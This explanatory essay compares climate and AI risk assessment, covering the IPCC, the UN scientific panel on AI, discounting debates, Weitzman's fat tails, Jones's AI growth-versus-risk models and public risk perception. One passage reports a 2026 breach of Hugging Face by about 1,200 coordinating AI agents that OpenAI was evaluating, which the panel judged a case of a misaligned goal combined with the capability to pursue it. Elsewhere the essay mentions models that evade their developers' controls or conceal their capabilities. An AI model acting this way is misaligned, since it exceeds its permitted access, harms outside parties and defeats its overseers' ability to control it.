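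One drawback of requiring governments' approval is that it makes an assessment more cautious, especially where the findings bear on ongoing negotiations. For the Fifth Assessment, governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Several of them were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement and didn't want either in the summary. Some authors complained that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. An AI assessment that needed approval would probably lose its frankest passages too, starting with any comparison of how safely American and Chinese companies test their models.

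The process is also slow. Full assessments have come about five to eight years apart, and governments can lengthen the gap by disagreeing about the schedule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that at one session they again failed to settle the timeline for the next reports and agreed only to a measure that let work continue in 2026.

### Words for probabilities

Governments and authors argue over words partly because the IPCC gives some of them fixed meanings. Its main terms for likelihood are:

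| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome that is virtually certain also counts as likely. A separate scale rates confidence from very low to very high, without numbers. Authors choose a confidence level by weighing how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

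Readers often don't take the IPCC's probability terms as intended. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities these terms conveyed in sentences from an IPCC report. The answers were too close to 50 per cent, with "very likely" read as less probable than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" as more probable. Answers also varied widely, partly in line with people's politics and views on climate change. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues found the same bias towards 50 per cent in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

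These were members of the public, and a minister with scientific advisers may do better. But the remedy takes little effort, and an AI assessment could adopt it wherever it has a probability to report, though often it won't have one. The confidence scale is probably more useful for AI, because it lets authors admit that experts disagree without inventing a number. The UN's new panel on AI says in its first report that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Readers can't tell from "may" how likely the panel thinks this is or how many of its members would call it likely.

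### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Accurate and clearly worded assessments can still go unused. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) and *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), David Cash, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues found that environmental assessments influence decisions when their users find them relevant, credible and legitimate. An assessment is relevant if it answers a question that someone has to decide, in time for the decision. It is credible if users trust its evidence and methods, and legitimate if they believe the process was fair and took their interests and values into account.

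The people who use an assessment judge whether it is credible and legitimate, so the same report can seem credible in Brussels and illegitimate in Nairobi. Improving an assessment on one criterion can also weaken it on another. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the IPCC more legitimate to them, but a scientist who has watched a delegate weaken a sentence may trust the summary less. Scientists working alone could write a more direct summary, but governments would find it easier to dismiss.

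The finding comes from comparing cases after the fact, which leaves some doubt about cause and effect, because people may call an assessment credible because it was influential. The criteria are still a reasonable way to look for weaknesses in a new institution.

### Two assessments of AI

AI now has two international assessments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. It began with an interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published by the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT). The first full report appeared in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contributed to each. Governments and international organisations nominated advisers, but the writers kept control of the text.

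The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the panel's membership at 40, with no more than two members from any one country or employer. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

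| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Climate science, effects and responses | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
| **Authorship** | Hundreds of authors, whom elected bureaux choose from nominees | About 100 experts under one chair, with government-nominated advisers | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints |
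| **Government approval** | Line by line for the summary | None | None |
| **Publication cycle** | Full assessments five to eight years apart | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, plus briefs on particular issues |
| **Access to company data** | Seldom needed for the core physical findings | No right to it | No right to it |

The UN's scientific panel on AI differs most from the IPCC in how its findings are approved. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026), a press release, states that the panel's findings are not subject even to UN review. When the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that "We can no longer say we did not know" (transcript in United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He is right, since the report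 went to every government, but a government can still say that it never agreed with the findings. That is harder to say after spending a week approving a report's sentences, as governments do at the IPCC.

The panel has been cautious even without approval. Ressa said it deliberately required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The members affirm their broad agreement with the report, but none has to endorse every point.

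The UN scientific panel on AI may be weakest in its legitimacy with people who distrust the whole enterprise. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects to the panel's description of its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". McNeil argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is partly a political choice, and that the panel warns about the concentration of AI in a few companies while promoting a spread of AI that depends on their investment. The criticism is fair about the choice of topics, but it doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong. The IPCC also claims to be policy-neutral and has survived much the same complaint.

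The two AI assessments have separate mandates, but they are also not fully independent of each other. Bengio is involved in both, and the panel's account of the "evidence dilemma" cites the International AI Safety Report. Governments should therefore give agreement between them less weight than agreement between two groups that had worked independently.

### Research that outruns the report

The IPCC can work slowly because its main conclusions change slowly. A finding about how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide usually still holds in the next report, with a narrower range. Much of what people want to know about AI changes faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions intended to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. It also cites a study in which the length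 of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, the length would grow by between three and eight times from one annual report to the next. Over seven years, about as long as an IPCC cycle, even the slower rate would multiply it by about 4,000. The trend may not last that long, but a report written to the IPCC's timetable would be badly out of date well before the next one appeared.

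The panel has responded by publishing faster. It first met in March 2026 and produced its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. This speed meant less scrutiny than the IPCC's drafts receive, since those go through two rounds of outside review. The panel describes its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the launch announcement from the United Nations (2026).

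The panel was faster still in September, when it published a brief on the summer's breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but neither did it take the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable. The panel released the brief unedited so that leaders would have it at the General Assembly. The IPCC could not produce anything as relevant within a few months of an event. But the accompanying press release includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which a contact group would probably have cut or reworded.

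Some findings about AI last longer than benchmark scores. In several years, developers will probably still have commercial reasons to release models early, and a test will probably still lose value once its answers are in the training data. An assessment body could put such findings in a thorough report every few years and cover the latest capabilities in short updates. The two AI assessments are already moving towards this division, though they have kept the annual report.

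### Evidence that belongs to the companies

Publishing faster doesn't help if the evidence isn't public. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide, as they do on a Hawaiian volcano, without an oil company's permission. Some oil companies kept quiet about their own research, but they never controlled the temperature measurements. A frontier AI developer controls much more of the relevant evidence, including how it trained a model, how the model behaved before release and what went wrong inside the company. The UN panel states that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. The companies also largely design the tests and set the thresholds at which they consider a model too risky to deploy, without standard outside checks. Assurance of safety therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill".

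Outsiders can learn a great deal by testing models already on the market, but they need permission to examine a model before its release. Some methods also require more than ordinary access. For example, researchers have trained classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest, but they can't apply these classifiers to a closed model unless the developer gives them access to that activity.

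The Hugging Face brief shows how assessment bodies depend on developers' records. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents coordinated through an internal software tool, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files during the period the panel examined. Nobody could have counted those messages without OpenAI's internal records. The breach had an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, but an assessment body might never learn of a similar failure that stayed within a developer's own network.

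Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier developers to engage with the panel. This may bring in useful information, but an assessor that relies on companies for voluntary access has a reason to be lenient with them, as an organic food certifier does when it is paid by the farms it inspects. Legal duties to disclose would be more dependable, but the panel can't impose them. It could publish what data it requested and which companies refused without needing new powers. Governments would then know whether evidence was missing because nobody had done the research or because a company wouldn't share it.

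### Does assessment change anything?

Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate* predicts that even a perfect report from the UN panel may be ignored. Global emissions have risen by more than half since the IPCC published its first report in 1990. Scientists diagnosed the problem and there were repeated calls for action, but those able to act carried on as before. Savage Minds expects AI to be harder still, because its companies are richer, there is less time, and rivals are competing more fiercely. It argues that the companies able to act don't want to, civil society lacks the power to act as it wishes, and no government is willing to go first. The essay concludes that people who care about AI should run for office instead of trying to influence those in power.

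Emissions have risen, but that doesn't show that the reports had no effect, which would require knowing what emissions would have been without them. Three researchers at the University of Sydney offer a more modest defence in Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons*. They accept that climate governance has yet to show that it can meaningfully reduce emissions, but credit it with keeping the world's attention on the risk and providing a forum for debating responsibilities. This defence is weak on its own, since a risk can hold the world's attention for thirty years without emissions falling.

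A Dutch lawsuit is better evidence that reports can matter. In 2019, in a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The figure was the low end of a range in the IPCC's 2007 report. The state did not dispute the underlying science, so the judges could concentrate on what the law required. The IPCC could not compel the Netherlands to act, but the court could, and it would have found it much harder to choose a number without the IPCC's work. One case in a small country cannot offset a global rise in emissions.

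The IPCC and the UN panel are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so it's odd to blame them for the policies that governments chose. Defenders of the IPCC can rightly say that assessment was never a substitute for action, but calling it a precondition goes too far. Governments can act without an international assessment, as the European Union did when it agreed on its AI Act before either AI assessment had published a full report. Without one, however, they are more likely to act on the wrong thing or to disagree about what the problem is.

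An authoritative report leads to action only if someone has both the power and a reason to act on it. In Hardie and Cartwright's terms, that person is a support factor. Savage Minds makes a strong case that this factor is often missing. This doesn't count against the reports, because even if voters elected the politicians the essay favors, those politicians would have to know which AI systems were dangerous.

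The dispute leads to different predictions. If the defenders are right, the panel's findings should appear first in European Union guidance, enforcement decisions and court rulings, because the EU already has a law, regulators and large fines. If the findings have not appeared there after several annual reports, Savage Minds will have been too generous, because the evidence will have had no effect even where authorities had the power to use it. The panel may not last long enough to settle the matter, since the General Assembly can reconsider its terms of reference in the session that begins in September 2027.

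## Deciding how much to spend when the chance of catastrophe is unknown

An assessment body can convince a government that a danger is real and still leave it with no idea how much to spend. Economists usually answer with cost-benefit analysis. They put a money value on everything a policy would gain or lose, multiply each uncertain item by its probability, and recommend the policy if the gains exceed the costs. (Whether to use prices or caps is a separate question.)

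Analysts put a dollar value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from the small risks that people accept for money. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with a one-in-10,000 annual chance of killing them. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use figures close to this.

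The method was hard to apply to climate change because most of the damage lies far in the future and nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be.

### What a distant harm is worth today

Economists discount future costs and benefits, counting a dollar of harm for less the later it happens. The rate they choose can matter more than anything they know about the climate. In the 2000s Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, used a rate of 1.4 per cent a year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, preferred about 6 per cent, according to *The Nordhaus Racket* (2018), an essay hostile to him. At Stern's rate, $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth about $250 billion today. At 6 per cent it is worth about $3 billion, so Stern would have spent over eighty times as much to prevent the same damage.

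Both sides worked from the same formula:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is pure time preference, or how much less a benefit counts just because it comes later. η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

Stern set ρ close to zero, because he saw no ethical reason to care less about people who are born later, and set η at 1. Nordhaus objected that the resulting discount rate was well below the market return on capital. If other investments earn more than emission cuts, a society could leave its descendants richer by making those investments instead. *Discounting Nordhaus* counters that using market returns to set the rate treats the preferences of people who own capital as those of the whole society. People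 who aren't born yet can't lend or borrow, so market rates don't reflect their preferences. The dispute is partly about ethics, so better climate science can't resolve it.

The choice of discount rate matters much less for AI if the danger is as close as some experts think. For $1 trillion of damage ten years away, the two rates give present values of about $870 billion and $560 billion, and other uncertainties about AI are much larger than that difference.

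### Weitzman's fat tails

The growth term in the discounting formula is based on the assumption that people in the future will be richer. After a catastrophe they would be poorer than people today, and an extra dollar would be worth more to them. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this possibility could matter more than all the other issues in the dispute over discounting.

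Weitzman's argument depends on the shape of the probability distribution. If the distribution has a thin tail, the probability of an outcome falls very fast as the outcome becomes more extreme. Adult heights have a thin tail, which is why nobody is four metres tall. If the tail is fat, the probability falls slowly. Weitzman showed that people with limited data should often use a fat tail even if the true distribution has a thin one, because they also have to estimate how widely outcomes spread. A record of mild outcomes is consistent with either a narrow spread or a wide spread and some luck. Because extreme events are rare, the record contains few of them and can't rule out the wide spread.

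A simplified case shows why this matters. Let x be the share of today's consumption that remains after some future disaster, between 0 and 1, with probability density a·x^(a−1). The chance that less than x remains is then x^a, so a smaller a means a fatter tail. Let the value of an extra dollar be x^(−2), which means that η is 2. A dollar is worth four times as much when half of consumption remains, and 10,000 times as much when a hundredth remains. The average value of an extra dollar is

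∫₀¹ a·x^(a−1)·x^(−2) dx = a/(a−2), if a is greater than 2.

If a is 2 or less, the average is infinite. Leaving pure time preference aside, an average of 3 means people should give up as much as three dollars now to guarantee one extra dollar in that uncertain future.

| a | Lowest share of consumption counted | Chance that less than 1% remains | Average value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
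| 3 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 2.1 | None | About 1 in 16,000 | 21 |
| 1.5 | None | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 | 297 |

Ordinary experience would hardly help anyone choose between these rows. The chance of losing more than half of consumption is 23 per cent when a is 2.1 and 27 per cent when a is 1.9, but the answer is 21 in the first case and infinite in the second.

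No society can pay an infinite price, so the analyst has to set a floor below which consumption can't fall or no longer counts. The last two rows leave out outcomes below the floor. Weitzman instead treats them as if they were at the floor, which would give 37 and 397. With either method, lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the answer more than ten times larger, though the outcomes between those two floors have a combined chance of less than one in a thousand.

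Weitzman called his general result the dismal theorem. He tied the floor to something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation, meaning what people would pay to reduce the chance of its end. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.01, and his formula implies that people should be willing to give up 33 per cent of their consumption to remove a half-per-cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.001 and the share rises to 83 per cent. Nobody knows whether either value is close to right.

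Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which suggested a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C. After adding the gases that thawing ground would release, he assumed a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He described these numbers as extremely crude, and they now look too high. The IPCC's 2021 assessment judged it very likely that a doubling would bring between 2 and 5°C of warming, excluding the effect of most such releases.

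### Nordhaus's objections

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about which distributions economists should use, but he thought the theorem applied only under limited conditions. A longer draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), sets out his argument in detail.

One objection is to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption implies that a society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in a hundred billion billion, and real societies don't behave like that. Weitzman had anticipated this objection, and wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by adding a floor on consumption, but the answer will then be a large number that depends on the floor.

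Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. In the table above, the tail is already fat when a is 3, yet the answer is a manageable 3. He looked at past collapses in consumption and concluded that their tail was too thin for the theorem to hold. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because societies survived those collapses, and Weitzman's point was that we can learn little from such a record about a disaster without precedent.

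His other main objection is that the theorem does not include policies. A fat tail justifies spending only if the spending makes extreme outcomes less likely. If no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, for example, they should not affect the budget, however terrible an impact would be.

Nordhaus advises analysts to check whether the best policy stops changing much as they include rarer events. A planner might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault because of the worst earthquake expected in a century, then repeat the exercise for a thousand years and ten thousand. If the distance barely changes, the usual analysis works. If it goes to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy to find. Nordhaus thought nobody had shown that climate change was a problem of this second kind, though he agreed that rare events could matter a great deal even when a best policy exists.

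### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Weitzman named "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might compare with climate change, though he considered climate change worse than the others. His reasons help us judge whether AI is a lesser danger. Astronomers know a lot about the orbits of asteroids and how often they have hit the Earth, which limits how likely a large impact can be. Countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, which makes it less likely that a modified crop will overrun the wild. Nothing comparable limits what might happen once AI systems are more capable than people. The energy researcher writing in Resources applies Weitzman's argument to AI and concludes that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies guardrails. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle how strong the guardrails should be or what they should cost.

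The worst case for AI is also simpler in one way. If everyone dies, the loss to people now alive is enormous but limited, so economists don't have to guess a limit on how bad it could be. They still have to guess its probability and what society would gain by taking the risk.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) works out how much extinction risk the economic gains from AI would justify. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year that people use it, though he calls the risk figures "completely made up". A year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. In his model, people should therefore use the AI for a while and then stop.

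How long they should use it depends on η, the number on which Stern and Nordhaus disagreed. Stern's value of 1 favoured caution about the climate, but here it favours taking more risk. If η is 1, they should carry on for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, with either value of η.

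In a second model, the danger is a single gamble that society takes when it adopts AI. In this model, AI can also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| η | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | The same, with deaths halved | Consumption becomes infinite | The same, with deaths halved |
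|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the answer, because money can improve a person's life only up to a limit. Longer lives change the answer a great deal. Cures and extinction both affect people's chance of dying, so Jones can compare them without converting either into money.

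Discounting the future less, as Stern wanted, doesn't always favour caution. In Jones's model, with η at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI brings no medical progress. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. Many readers will distrust the model's assumptions because of this result. Jones notes that the model treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, and that many people would consider the second worse.

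The models also leave out the option of adopting AI later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Jones acknowledges that delay might be best if that option were available. Tom Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, includes a pause for safety work and lets the economy grow without advanced AI. This growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people still get richer while they wait.

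### How much should a government spend on safety?

Jones later took the arrival of AI as given and asked how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per head.

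Jones's baseline case assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction about ten years from now and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. When he varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent. It is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in a third of them, mostly those in which the risk is small or spending achieves little.

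These shares look too high on the paper's own figures, at least in the March 2025 draft. In the baseline case, ten years of spending reduces the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. But spending 15.8 per cent of an $85,000 GDP per head costs about $134,000 over ten years. The equations appear to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If they counted the cost of all ten, the baseline case would justify no spending. Even 1 per cent of GDP would cost $8,500 per person over the decade and reduce the risk by an amount worth only about $3,400. The abstract of the published chapter still says that at least 1 per cent is justified in most of the cases considered. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right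 number is.

People should still pay a lot to remove a 1 per cent chance of dying, despite this problem. But it shows that the right amount to spend depends heavily on what each dollar of safety spending achieves, which nobody has measured.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce risk. They describe measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these measures would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Per dollar, that is roughly twenty times the effect Jones assumes in his baseline, though Jones considers only AI and only extinction.

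The basic sum is short. Reducing the chance that all 330 million people in a country die by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million each, they are worth $3.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley make the test harder for themselves:

1. They assume that a catastrophe kills five-ninths of Americans, so the measures save about 181,500 lives.
2. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US transport department's range, which gives $1.27 trillion.
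3. They discount this at 7 per cent for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, which leaves $646 billion.

The benefit still exceeds the cost. If the reduction is 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and the other assumptions are less severe, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

They support the figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. Across thousands of imagined worlds that fit everything we know about our own, they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This is a judgment, and the case fails the harder test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points. The AI part is easier to defend because it costs so little. Most of the money would go to pandemic preparation, with only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Under the harder test, that sum pays for itself if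 it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of all the people who might live in the distant future. If governments counted it, they would have to impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Weitzman's analysis has much the same problem without a floor.

### What changes when the risk is AI

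Weitzman's argument depends on three conditions, and AI seems to meet two of them. The possible losses are unlimited, or at least enormous, and experience doesn't put an upper limit on their probability. The third condition, which comes from Nordhaus's objection, is that some policy must make the worst outcomes less likely. Cutting emissions is known to reduce warming, but researchers have much less evidence that any of the many proposals for AI would stop a highly capable system from causing a catastrophe.

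The probabilities for climate change and AI also rest on different kinds of evidence. Weitzman's estimate of the chance of extreme warming was crude, but it came from physical models and measurements, and later work could narrow it. Estimates for AI come mostly from judgment. Shulman and Thornley rely on Toby Ord's figure of 10 per cent over a century. Ord multiplied two judgments, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI and a 20 per cent chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley also mention that machine-learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly.

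When the chance of catastrophe is unknown, people can easily choose a probability that justifies what they already want. In Jones's spending model, lowering the assumed baseline risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces optimal spending to zero. A proposal is more trustworthy if it is worthwhile across a wide range of guesses about the risk. Spending ten billion dollars on safety research meets this test because it needs to achieve so little to be worthwhile, but spending a tenth of GDP does not.

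Delaying AI also sacrifices more than moving away from fossil fuels does. A country that replaces a coal plant with wind turbines still gets its electricity. Weitzman recognised that the country might regret the expense if warming turned out to be mild, but it would have lost mainly money. Postponing advanced AI may delay medical treatments, and AI has no obvious substitute.

By Jones's figures, if AI would halve a death rate of 1 per cent, each year of delay would result in the deaths of an additional 0.5 per cent of the population, or 1.65 million people in a country of 330 million. Counting only those lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The true threshold is probably lower, because many of the people whom treatment would save are old and would gain fewer years, and medical progress takes time to reach patients.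 A pause in training larger models also need not stop doctors and biologists from using existing ones. But delay would still lead to some deaths, which an argument based only on the chance of catastrophe leaves out.

### Precaution and robustness

Some people would rather not base the decision on invented probabilities. The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, adopted at the UN's 1992 environment summit. Under this version, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. For AI, this supports starting inexpensive safeguards now, such as safety research and testing before release. It doesn't help governments decide how much to spend, because they still need cost-benefit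 analysis to judge which measures are cost-effective.

The strong version of the precautionary principle requires whoever wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. It would keep a frontier model off the market until its developer had proved that the model won't cause a catastrophe, which no developer can currently do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong principle forbids every option when there are risks on both sides. If releasing a model might kill people and withholding it might leave others to die of curable diseases, the principle rules out both. Its defenders can reply that causing an extinction is a worse mistake than delaying a technology, because only the delay can be reversed. That is a good reason to lean towards caution, but not to ignore its downsides. Weitzman considered his own theorem a kind of precautionary principle, and worried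 that taking it literally would "freeze all progress". He wanted governments to apply it case by case.

Researchers at the policy institute RAND developed robust decision making, a method for choosing policies without first agreeing on one set of probabilities. Analysts test each policy against a very large number of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, revise it, and test it again. They recommend a policy that does tolerably well in most of the futures, even if it is the best in none. Water planners have used the method because they must build reservoirs and pipes without knowing how much rain will fall.

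One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between the results of a choice and those of the best available choice. Suppose a country can spend $400 billion on reducing catastrophic risk. If it spends the money and the danger turns out to be imaginary, its regret is $400 billion. If it doesn't, and the spending would have produced the full $3.3 trillion benefit, its regret is $2.9 trillion after subtracting the cost. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should spend the money, and it can decide this without knowing how likely either outcome is.

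The same search for a robust choice gives no clear answer about delay, because the answer still depends on how much waiting would reduce the chance of extinction, which nobody knows. A needless year of delay could lead to 1.65 million deaths, a loss of $16.5 trillion at $10 million per life. If the year would have reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, failing to wait would cost $33 trillion minus the $16.5 trillion cost of the delay, so the regret would also be $16.5 trillion. Failing to wait is the larger regret only if the reduction would have been more than one percentage point. The result also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they include one in which the whole human future is at stake, it will dominate the comparison, as Weitzman's tail did.

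When no fixed policy does well, practitioners of robust decision making often recommend one that changes with the evidence. For AI, a government could fund safety research immediately and decide in advance which discoveries would trigger a delay, such as a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen or evades its developer's controls. It would then accept the large losses from waiting only if the danger looked real. This approach works for reservoirs because planners can watch the water level fall for years. For AI, it requires that the warning come before the catastrophe and from a model that isn't concealing what it can do.

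## How the public comes to worry about a risk, and how parties divide over it

Voters influence how much a government spends on a danger, and few of them weigh dangers the way a cost-benefit analyst does. In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked League of Women Voters members, students, business club members and professional risk assessors to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. As *Rating the Risks* describes, participants gave 10 to the item they thought least risky and scaled the others against it, so 200 meant twenty times as risky.

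The experts' risk scores followed annual deaths so closely that they seem to have equated risk with annual deaths. The other groups' scores correlated only moderately with deaths. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of all 30 items, while the experts put it twentieth.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

To find out what lay people meant by risk, the researchers asked about nine features of each item, including whether people accept the risk voluntarily, how new it is, whether they can control it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how much they dread it. Ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap is to kill predicted the risk perceived by League members and students almost perfectly when combined with their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine features predicted the experts' judgments.

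The features overlapped so much that two underlying factors could represent them. Later researchers named these dread risk and unknown risk, and often found a third, the number of people exposed, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*

Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about one in two million in the coming year. That figure left out later deaths from cancer and came from a model of an accident that nobody had seen, so the gap doesn't show that the public was simply wrong. The lay groups gave great weight to the worst case, which is roughly what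 Weitzman later urged economists to do.

The near-perfect prediction is for group averages across 30 hazards. It helps explain why nuclear power frightens people more than X-rays do, but does much less to explain why one person worries more than a neighbour. People may also report dread partly because they already consider something dangerous.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied the same approach to AI. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts generally thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups largely agreed about medical diagnosis and criminal misuse, but not about AI deciding legal cases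 or making political decisions.

This gap resembles the nuclear one, but unlike that one, it isn't evidence that the public overestimates the danger. The risk assessors of the 1970s could compare most of their judgments with death statistics. AI experts have no such statistics for most of the 71 scenarios, and many of them have built careers on the technology. Brauner and colleagues also note that people who consider a technology useful tend to consider it safe, a pattern psychologists have found across many technologies. Someone who comes to rely on a chatbot may start to worry less about AI without having learned anything about its safety.

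### Distance and the finite pool of worry

Climate change kills people, but for a long time it frightened far fewer people than nuclear power did. Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, argued that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that recent personal experience strongly affects how worried they are. Nobody can directly experience a change in a thirty-year average of weather. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Weber still holds that climate change fails to evoke enough fear or dread to motivate action.

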